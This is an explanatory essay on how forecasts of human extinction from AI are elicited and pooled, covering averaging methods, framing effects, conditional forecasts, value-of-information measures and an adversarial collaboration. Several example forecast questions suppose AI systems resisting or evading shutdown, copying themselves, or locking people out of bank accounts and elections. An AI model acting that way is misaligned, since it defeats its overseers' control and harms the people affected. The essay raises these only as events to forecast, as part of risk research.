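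The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it treats new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds of extinction, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the five people revise their answers before pooling or someone revises the pooled figure afterwards. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean. If the five revise first, their mean rises to 17.4%, but doubling the odds of the original mean gives 21.8%. The drawback of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to the lowest answers. If one person moves from one in 100,000 to one in a trillion, the pooled estimate falls by a factor of 25, even though that person's view has hardly changed in any practical sense.

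A single zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other four people think, because the method multiplies the estimates together. Analysts usually leave zeros out, but this can perversely raise the pooled estimate when someone becomes more sceptical. In the last row of the table, the most sceptical of the five drops to zero, and the pooled estimate rises from 0.64% to 3.2%. The alternative is to replace each zero with a very small number, but the result then depends partly on the number the analyst chooses.

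The median avoids all these problems because it ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. This is sensible for data like the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's), which probably include some careless entries. One participant remembered people who rated an event as more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and a forecaster who predicted that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation on the questions that have resolved. But many of those questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is weak evidence about which average suits a question about extinction. The median also discards information that may matter. If 49 people in a hundred thought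 extinction nearly certain and the other 51 thought it nearly impossible, the median would be close to zero.

The choice of average has a large effect in the tournament's own data. When each participant's estimate for AI is converted into a constant risk per year and zeros are left out, the arithmetic mean is 0.12% a year, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean is 0.0055%. The highest is 22 times the lowest. For asteroids and other non-human causes, the factor is 179. Comparing the mean from one study with the median from another can easily produce a bigger gap than the one between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

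### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These are close to the experts' medians of 6% and 3%.

FRI then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. This time it showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), an American dying of a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. Their median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The figure for extinction is 750,000 times lower than the same population's answer in percentages.

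In the second survey, respondents answered in odds and also saw examples of extremely improbable events, so we can't tell from the result which change caused the drop. They had also had time to reconsider, though it would be surprising if that alone had moved them so far. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the main cause. One thought it was the examples, because someone who has just read about a 1 in 10,000,000 chance will think of numbers of that size. Another thought it was the format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, and so associate each format with a different range of probabilities. That reader also observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand like a high one, although they are the same number.

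One of these readers proposed a further experiment that could separate the two explanations. Some people would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Others would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). If estimates fell sharply in the first group but not in the second, the examples would be the cause.

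Most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind, and in each survey they built an answer from whatever the question supplied. The examples gave people a sense of scale that they had lacked, but the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Comparison values can help, as when Karger told Rodriguez the lightning figure and her estimate of the risk from bee and wasp stings moved much closer to the truth. In that case, though, the true figure was near the comparison. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other non-human causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is about 650 times lower, and it would imply that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI add almost nothing.

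Polls that offer words instead of numbers avoid this problem but are less precise. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 34% of respondents said human extinction within a century was somewhat or very likely. The typical respondent therefore didn't think it likely, which is consistent with an estimate of either 5% or 1 in 15 million.

### Would experts do the same?

If the experts' answers are as easily shifted as the public's, the 3% for extinction from AI is largely a product of the questionnaire. The reader who raised this possibility asked whether the often-quoted finding that a typical AI expert sees a risk of a few per cent might have been "1 in 50,000" under another format. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that the team had thought a lot about framing effects but little about this one, and that its size had surprised them. The employee expected the effect to be smaller in the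 tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities than the public is.

The sceptical reader accepted that a change of format would affect both groups less than the public, but pointed out that the public's estimates had changed by a factor of nearly a million. The superforecasters' estimates could fall a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, and both would still have changed far less than the public's. Applied to the tournament's medians for AI, these hypothetical reductions would leave the experts at 0.0003% and the superforecasters at 0.00038%. A change of format could therefore, in principle, lower both estimates and remove the disagreement between the groups.

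There is some reason to doubt that anything so dramatic would happen, because the tournament's participants answered in percentages but still gave tiny numbers when they thought a risk was tiny. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the experts' median for asteroids and the like by 2100 was 0.004%. On the other hand, the briefing material for the AI question may also have anchored answers. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who gave AI a 22% chance of causing extinction suspected that these figures had pulled answers down, because people didn't want to sound more alarmed than the most prominent pessimists.

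FRI made eliciting small probabilities a research priority after the tournament. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, wrote that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to overestimate its probability once someone asks them to think about it. Morris outlined one test of whether a skilled forecaster's judgements of tiny probabilities contradict each other, and another that would ask skilled forecasters about simulated worlds where the experimenters know the true probabilities. Morris also suggested asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike, so they don't have to invent a number.

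The results of such tests also matter for policy. Morris cites an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, replied that people rarely think about events with a probability of one in a hundred million, so they are probably more likely to write 0.001% when they should write 0.000001% than the reverse. If he is right, published estimates of tiny risks are more often too high than too low. Pinsent suggested that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and then a number within it. He would also show them what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for four-fifths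 of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

### Small changes in the question

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, has deliberately varied the wording of its questions. In 2022 it asked some respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely *human inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

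The second event is a special case of the first, because AI could also cause human extinction in ways other than humanity failing to control it, such as a government deliberately using it to design a weapon. The narrower event can't be more probable, yet the people asked about it gave a median estimate twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that the longer question described a mechanism, and people find an outcome easier to believe when the question describes how it might happen.

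AI Impacts repeated both versions in 2023 and obtained the same two medians. It also added a version that asked about the next hundred years, and the median was 5%, the same as for the version with no deadline. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within the century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. The means for the three versions were between 14% and 19%, so in this survey switching from the median to the mean changed the result more than any rewording did.

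The same survey contains a larger discrepancy in its forecasts of AI capabilities. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so although there are ways to reconcile the answers, the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording. Anyone using these surveys to estimate when AI might become dangerous could choose either date.

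### How bad is a catastrophe?

Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster should raise its probability, sometimes by a very large amount. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, using a three-round *Delphi study* that ran from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, and between rounds they see the whole panel's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

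The panel considered 24 risks, from fraud to weapons development, and each expert rated only those within their own field. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparably grave harm that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies took no further AI-specific measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

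These numbers are very different from the tournament's. Its superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, and its AI experts gave 0.35%. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. Their own threshold is about 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An event could meet the financial threshold without killing anybody.

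We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the threshold, because the two studies differ in many other ways. The Delphi panel answered three years after the tournament, when AI was far more capable. Its members assumed a particular scenario, whereas the tournament's participants gave all-things-considered estimates. When the panel assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high estimates can pull upwards, whereas FRI reports medians.

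Dividing each answer among five boxes may also have raised the figures. A person with no firm opinion might put something in every box, and an even split would give catastrophe 20%. Entering 0.01% for catastrophe takes deliberate effort, because the other four boxes must then add up to 99.99%. Even under the more reassuring scenario, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. This could be because many experts were reluctant to leave the catastrophe box nearly empty, although some surely believed their estimates.

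Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on their definitions. They use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the harms already exceed that sum every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for the fourth level and too small for the fifth. They also doubt that the different kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Readers cannot combine the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the panel never estimated that and a single AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under more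 than one heading.

Even the ranking of the risks changed with the question. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when only those with relevant expertise rated severity.

When the question about nuclear weapons used a much lower death threshold, experts' estimates were only slightly higher and superforecasters' were lower. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 3.4% chance, and superforecasters 1.83%, that nuclear weapons would kill more than 800 million people by 2050. In a later study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, FRI asked about a nuclear attack or war that would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The five-year difference in deadlines can't account for much of this pattern. The groups had different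 members, and some may have had better information, but people are also known to respond too weakly to the size of a number when a question gives them only one number.

The tournament left a wide gap between its thresholds for global catastrophe and extinction. A reader of Morris's post suspected that many forecasters who meant to estimate extinction were really imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. That would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors out of eight billion people, many more than the 5,000 in the definition of extinction. If so, some of the extinction estimates are higher than the forecasters would give for extinction as defined. The reader recommended asking about several thresholds in between, which would reveal any such error.

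### Disagreement under identical wording

Differences in definitions can't explain the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions, with the same deadlines and answer format. FRI also summarised both groups' forecasts with medians. The experts don't seem to simply prefer bigger numbers either, since they agreed with the superforecasters that the risk of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes is tiny.

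That agreement may be partly due to the long record of past impacts, which could have kept the format from influencing participants' answers. They had no such record for AI. The format might affect experts and superforecasters differently where evidence is scarce, and nobody can rule that out until both groups answer the same questions in odds.

Answers can be unstable even when the format stays the same. Both groups' estimates for natural pathogens fell tenfold, so the level of either estimate deserves little confidence. The ratio between them hardly changed, however, and a comparison between groups can remain accurate if an error affects both equally. That doesn't always happen. On engineered pathogens, only the superforecasters' estimate fell, which changed the ratio.

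Difficulty with very small probabilities also doesn't explain well why forecasters disagree at the top of the scale. A superforecaster's choice between one in a million and one in a billion may be close to arbitrary. But an AI expert who thinks extinction by 2100 is nearly certain and a colleague who puts it at one in a thousand hold different beliefs, and no plausible change of format would reconcile them. Saeri and colleagues found a similar disagreement in the Delphi panel, whose members shared a detailed scale and saw one another's reasoning. After three rounds, the panelists mostly agreed on the intermediate levels of harm but differed sharply on how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

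## How does a conditional forecast report a change of belief?

Two people who both put the probability of extinction from AI at 1% may disagree about what would raise it to 5%. One might raise their estimate if an AI system resisted being switched off, while the other may already expect that and have allowed for it. A conditional forecast, P(U|c), shows this difference by giving the probability of extinction, U, if an intermediate event, c, happens. Simple arithmetic then gives the size of the change, the opposite change if c doesn't happen, and the amount the forecaster expects to learn.

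### Three answers determine a fourth

Participants in FRI's studies of AI risk gave three numbers for each question: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). Nobody had to ask them for P(U|not c), because the *law of total probability* fixes it:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

Rearranging gives

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports one superforecaster's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The respondent gave a 0.1% probability, P(U), that humans would go extinct by 2100 (a population below 5,000) with AI as a proximate cause. They gave a 0.5% probability, P(c), that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or housing by 2030. If that happened, they put the probability of extinction, P(U|c), at 10%.

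The probability that both the lockout and extinction happen is therefore 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. This is half of the respondent's total probability of extinction. The other half comes from futures without a lockout, which have a probability of 99.5%, so P(U|not c) is 0.0005/0.995, or about 0.05%. If 2030 passes without a lockout, the respondent's estimate should fall by about half.

Not every set of three answers is possible. Suppose someone gives P(U) = 0.1%, P(c) = 20% and P(U|c) = 1%. The probability of both events is then 0.2%, twice the probability of extinction by any route. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, and McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made it at first. Their survey software therefore checked each answer against the condition

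P(U) > P(U|c) × P(c)

and asked for a revision if the answer failed. The researchers followed up on any answers that were still incoherent at the end.

The check doesn't show which number a forecaster should change. The person in the example could raise P(U) above 0.2%, lower P(c) below 10% or lower P(U|c) below 0.5%. Any of these changes would make the forecast coherent, but they represent quite different opinions.

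The same condition means that P(U|c) must stay below P(U)/P(c), which was 20% for the superforecaster in the real example. A forecaster with a high baseline can pass this check and still imply a probability above 100%. For example, answers of P(U) = 60%, P(c) = 50% and P(U|c) = 10% pass, but the formula then gives P(U|not c) = 110%. People with baselines below 1% can't make this error unless they think c almost certain, so it hardly matters for sceptics, but some of the most worried participants in FRI's work started at 60% or more.

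### Why a forecaster can't expect to become more worried

The superforecaster has a 0.5% chance of moving to an estimate of 10% and a 99.5% chance of moving to 0.05%, and the probability-weighted average of these estimates must equal the baseline of 0.1%. This person will almost certainly be less worried by 2030, but the small chance of a hundredfold increase balances the likely fall.

A coherent forecaster can therefore say which direction of change is more likely, but can't expect their estimate to rise on average. Anyone who expects that has a reason to raise the estimate today. One sceptic in the 2023 project, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, noticed this problem halfway through. The participant put the chance of changing their forecast within seven years at about 50%, and thought that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that the forecast might be too low and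 raised it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%. This reasoning justified an increase, but not specifically a tenfold one, because the right size depends on how high the later estimate might go. The participant later raised the forecast tenfold again, admitting that there was very little logic behind it.

The rule also limits how likely a sceptic can consistently think it is that they will greatly raise their estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of it reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster with an estimate of one in a million, who can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever rising to 0.1%. A very low estimate therefore implies a confident prediction that no seriously alarming evidence will turn up. Someone who readily admits that the next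 decade of AI might frighten them should probably have an estimate above one in a million.

### Points, ratios and odds

There are several ways to report the size of an update. The simplest is to subtract the old probability from the new one and give the difference in percentage points. *Relative risk* is the new probability divided by the old, P(U|c)/P(U). A third measure uses odds, p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule says that

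odds of U after c = odds of U before × P(c|U)/P(c|not U)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of c if U happens divided by the probability of c if U doesn't. It also equals the new odds divided by the old odds, so the three survey answers are enough to calculate it.

| Change in P(U) | Percentage points | Relative risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | +9.9 | 100 | 111 |
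| 0.1% to 0.2% | +0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 15% to 18% | +3 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| 50% to 90% | +40 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 90% to 99% | +9 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 25% to 6.2% | −18.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In percentage points, the superforecaster's move from 0.1% to 10% is only slightly larger than a move from 90% to 99%. As a relative risk, it is far larger, at 100 compared with 1.1. But a person who goes from 90% to 99% has cut their estimate of humanity's chance of survival from one in ten to one in a hundred, which is a substantial change. Relative risk understates this change because it can never exceed 1/P(U), so a forecaster who starts at 50% can at most double their estimate. The likelihood ratio has no such limit and gives equal weight to changes at either end of the scale. At low baselines, it is nearly the same as relative risk.

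The likelihood ratio also helps to test whether an answer is believable. The superforecaster's three numbers imply that P(c|U) is 50% and P(c|not U) is about 0.45%. This means that, if AI causes extinction by 2100, there is a 50% chance that a mass lockout occurs by 2030. That is a surprisingly specific claim about how extinction would happen, and the respondent may not have noticed making it.

Karger and colleagues recommend using the change in absolute probability to decide which dangers to reduce. Halving a risk of one in 1,000 and halving a risk of one in 100,000 both give a relative risk of 0.5, but the first lowers the probability by a hundred times as much.

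Relative risks can be multiplied only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for an infection. Vaccination halves a person's risk, and learning that a person known to be vaccinated has also been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so the combined factor is 1.75. If two warning signs usually appear together, the second adds little once the first has occurred, and multiplying their separate relative risks would count the same evidence twice. Forecasters therefore have to consider each combination of answers, and four yes-or-no questions have sixteen combinations.

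### How much is an answer worth?

A useful question needs both a reasonable chance of an informative answer and an answer that would change someone's mind. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction but which they suppose has a probability below one in 100,000. They compare it with small naval clashes in the South China Sea, which are far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely affect the long-run risk.

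Their own early measure, the *Evidence Ratio*, captured only part of this. It divided the gap between a group's average forecasts with and without the event by the typical spread of forecasts in each case. A question therefore scored well if the two averages were far apart and forecasters largely agreed in each case. But the formula does not include P(c), so a nearly impossible event could score as well as one with a 50% chance of happening.

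FRI's later measure, the *value of information* (VOI), includes it:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) || P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) || P(U))

KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a new probability q and an old probability p, it is

KL(q || p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The formula is easier to understand as a gain in the logarithmic score, ln(f). If the lockout has occurred and the superforecaster now believes in a 10% chance of extinction, reporting 10% gives an expected score of −0.325. Keeping the old forecast of 0.1% would give −0.692, because the penalty is heavy if extinction follows. The difference, 0.367, is the KL divergence, which is the forecaster's expected gain from updating, judged by the updated belief. VOI averages this gain over both possible answers to c, before the forecaster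 knows which is correct.

The unit is the *nat*, which simply means that the calculation uses natural logarithms. For the superforecaster it runs as follows:

| | Lockout by 2030 | No lockout by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this answer | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Updated P(U) | 10% | 0.05% |
| KL divergence from 0.1% | 0.367 | 0.00015 |
| Probability × KL divergence | 0.00183 | 0.00015 |

The two products add up to a VOI of 0.00198 nats. On its own this number means very little, and it looks tiny partly because the forecaster began so close to certainty. Even an oracle that revealed whether AI would cause extinction could add little on average, since it would almost always confirm what the forecaster already thought. The expected gain from such an oracle is the *entropy* of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

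H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − P(not U) × ln P(not U)

At P(U) = 0.1% the entropy is 0.00791 nats, compared with 0.693 at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. Dividing VOI by entropy gives the *percentage of maximum VOI* (POM VOI). Here it is 0.00198/0.00791, or about 25%, as McCaslin and colleagues report. By this measure, the lockout question is worth about a quarter as much to the respondent as the oracle's answer.

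Few questions come close to that. Rosenberg and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a forecaster's estimate is 20% and she sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's POM VOI is only about 2%, even though most people would call it important, because she would still be very unsure about the outcome for humanity after either answer.

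A forecaster at the other extreme gives c an 80% chance but would stay at 0.1% whether or not c happens. Both KL terms are then zero, and so is VOI. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which has no bearing on AI. A question about AI can also have no value to a particular person. Three of the other superforecasters who answered the lockout question didn't change their estimates.

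The respondent's 25% is an average over both answers, and about 92% of the VOI comes from a lockout, which has a probability of one in 200. The forecaster will most likely see no lockout, and the gain will then be only about 2% of the entropy. A high VOI also doesn't mean that every answer makes the forecaster more certain. A lockout would make this person much less certain, by moving their forecast from 0.1% to 10%. McCaslin and colleagues describe the KL divergence after a positive answer as equal to the fall in entropy, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

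The percentage is also sensitive to rounding. If the respondent's "0.1%" was rounded from 0.06%, the POM VOI would be 48%, and if it was rounded from 0.14%, about 17%. A ranking of questions based on a few sceptics' answers could therefore easily change if they had rounded differently.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their participants were making changes near zero, and they considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. However, VOI ranks the smaller move higher only when it is divided by entropy. If the event prompting each move has a 10% chance of happening, the VOI is 0.00004 nats for the smaller move and 0.00037 for the larger. This makes the larger move eight times as valuable, compared with 900 times under a measure based on the Brier score. Dividing by entropy reverses the order, giving 0.56% for the smaller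 move and 0.09% for the larger. The version in nats suits a reader who wants to know how much there is to learn, while the percentage allows for how little a confident forecaster has left to learn.

### Measuring what two people would still dispute

VOI concerns one person. To find out whether an event would bring two people together, FRI uses the *value of discrimination* (VOD). The starting point is their present disagreement, which is the sum of two KL divergences: what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob were right, and what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if she were. The same sum gives their disagreement after c and after not c. VOD is then

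VOD = present disagreement − expected disagreement once c resolves

A positive VOD means the forecasters should expect to disagree less, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more. Dividing VOD by their present disagreement expresses it as a percentage of its maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob puts both chances at 1%. If AGI arrives, both would then say the chance of doom is 60%. If it doesn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement is now 2.95 nats, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived or rise to 3.52 nats if it didn't.

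To average the last two figures, one needs a single probability for AGI, and they hold opposite views. FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds, which here comes to 50%. Expected disagreement is then 1.76 nats and VOD about 1.19, or 40% of what they started with. (The report on the 2023 project uses base-10 logarithms, which turn 1.19 into 0.52 and leave the percentages unchanged.)

However, neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50%. Alice expects AGI, so she expects their disagreement to almost vanish. Bob expects no AGI, and by his own probabilities their disagreement will grow from 2.95 to about 3.49 nats. The positive VOD comes from averaging their probabilities of AGI. It is a reasonable summary for an outsider who doesn't know which of them to trust, but not a prediction they share.

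VOD can easily be negative. Suppose Ann is at 20% and Ben is at 1%, and both give some accident a 50% chance of happening. Ann would move to 35% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't, while Ben would stay at 1% either way. Their disagreement starts at 0.61 nats and would rise to 1.35 with the accident or fall to 0.07 without it. The average is 0.71, so the VOD is about −0.10. VOD can never be positive when two people agree on how likely an event is and only one of them would react to it. That person must expect to move away from the other as much as toward them, on average, and the measure gives extra weight to large gaps. An event can therefore be very informative to one side of a debate and still be expected to increase the disagreement.

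### Evidence and causes

A conditional forecast describes what someone would believe after learning that an event had happened. It doesn't imply that the event would make catastrophe more or less likely. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively" and recognised that participants could read this in two ways. On an all-else-equal reading, they would isolate the effect of the event. On an all-things-considered reading, they would also ask what else must be true if it happened. Judging from the written explanations, the researchers think most participants used the second reading. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require causal links either, or ask the experts they interviewed whether they had any in mind.

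The two readings can point in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues mention regulation, which might reduce the risk from AI but might also pass only because AI had become frightening. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI will prove dangerous. Without regulation, the forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% if AI is dangerous and 0.2% if it is not. Regulation would halve the risk in either case. The forecaster expects governments to regulate in 80% of the dangerous futures and only 10% of the safer ones. The forecaster's probability of extinction is then 3.4% if regulation passes and 0.7% if it does not. The forecaster would therefore become much more worried on hearing that regulation had passed, despite believing that it halves the risk.

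One worried participant reasoned similarly about economic growth above 15% in a single year. This person took such growth to mean that AI far beyond human ability already existed, and said their estimate would fall to perhaps 25% if humanity had lived through that year. They would lower it because humanity had survived, not because the growth had made anyone safer.

Readers easily confuse the two interpretations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about *Conditional Trees*, a reader was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" (a serious but limited AI accident or abuse) as without one. The reader accepted that a warning shot would be evidence of a more dangerous world, but pointed out that it might also reduce the risk by frightening governments and companies into acting. The experts' figure combines both effects,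 and their answers don't separate them. The figure doesn't show that preventing the warning shot would halve the danger, because the underlying causes of the danger could remain.

Policymakers usually need the causal answer. To get it, Karger and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing this with a forecast for the world as it is. The premise is deliberately unrealistic. Forecasters asked about a carbon tax adopted "by 2050" may imagine politicians adopting it only after Florida is under water, and so associate such taxes with disaster. If the policy takes effect immediately, forecasters don't have to guess when or why it was adopted. However, nobody can ever check the answer, because the policy won't actually take effect that day.

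### Predicting one's own opinion

P(U|c) is also a prediction about the forecaster's own mind, and people may be poor at such predictions. McCaslin and colleagues say that we don't know whether conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. They suggest going back to the participants after the 2030 questions resolve and comparing their new estimates with the ones they had predicted.

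Even a rational forecaster might fail a simple version of that test. By 2030 the superforecaster will know much more than whether a lockout took place. The stated 10% is an average over everything else that could happen by then, so 2% or 30% might be a sensible estimate once those events are known. If there is no lockout and the estimate stays at 0.1%, the respondent may have forgotten to lower it as promised, or may have lowered it and then raised it again because of some other event. Surveying more people wouldn't solve the problem, because they will all have lived through the same events. Comparing many questions would help more, since the researchers could see whether people changed their estimates more on the subjects where they had promised larger changes.

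Forecasters may also interpret the wording of c differently, so that their conditional forecasts are about different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried forecaster may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that only technically meets the criteria. If the actual event is trivial, the worried forecaster could reasonably decline to make the promised update. If it is grave, the sceptic could reasonably become far more alarmed than their conditional forecast had indicated.

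## Why did forecasters at 20% and 0.12% stay apart after weeks of discussion?

Some readers of the 2022 results thought that participants had failed to persuade one another because they had too many other questions to spend enough time on AI, and because too few of them could argue the case for alarm well. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this idea with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss only the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, beginning before 2100. At the end, the two camps' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

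### Two camps of eleven

The eleven sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. FRI picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the "concerned" camp, FRI wanted people who would give a probability above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the eleven also had good public track records on short-run forecasts.

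FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference arose because the sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

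Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for events that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when discussion on the project's forum became combative.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for intermediate questions. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four that they spent about an hour on. Some of the hour-long questions were more careful versions of the ten-minute ones. All but one of the 37 resolve by 2030.

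### Small movements

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

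The medians moved towards each other, but often for reasons unrelated to the other camp's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six re-examined how often the arrival of modern humans led to the extinction of other human species, and found the record less bleak than expected. One sceptic doubled their estimate because most other people's were higher. Another halved theirs, to 0.1%, after a step-by-step analysis produced an answer about a hundred times lower than their original one.

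The two camps were also closer than their medians suggest. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The sceptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, while the concerned group's median was only about 170 times the sceptics' median.

When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptical group's was 1%. The gap was therefore not mainly about whether a few people would survive a disaster.

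### What each camp most wanted to know

The table below shows the questions resolving by 2030 that had the highest value of information for each camp. The first four come from the concerned camp's list and the other five from the sceptics'. U is existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The last column gives the value of discrimination as a share of current disagreement, for the median of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. A negative value means the pair should expect to disagree more.

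| Event by 2030 | Concerned P(c) | Concerned P(U\|c) | Sceptics P(c) | Sceptics P(U\|c) | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% | −10.3% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
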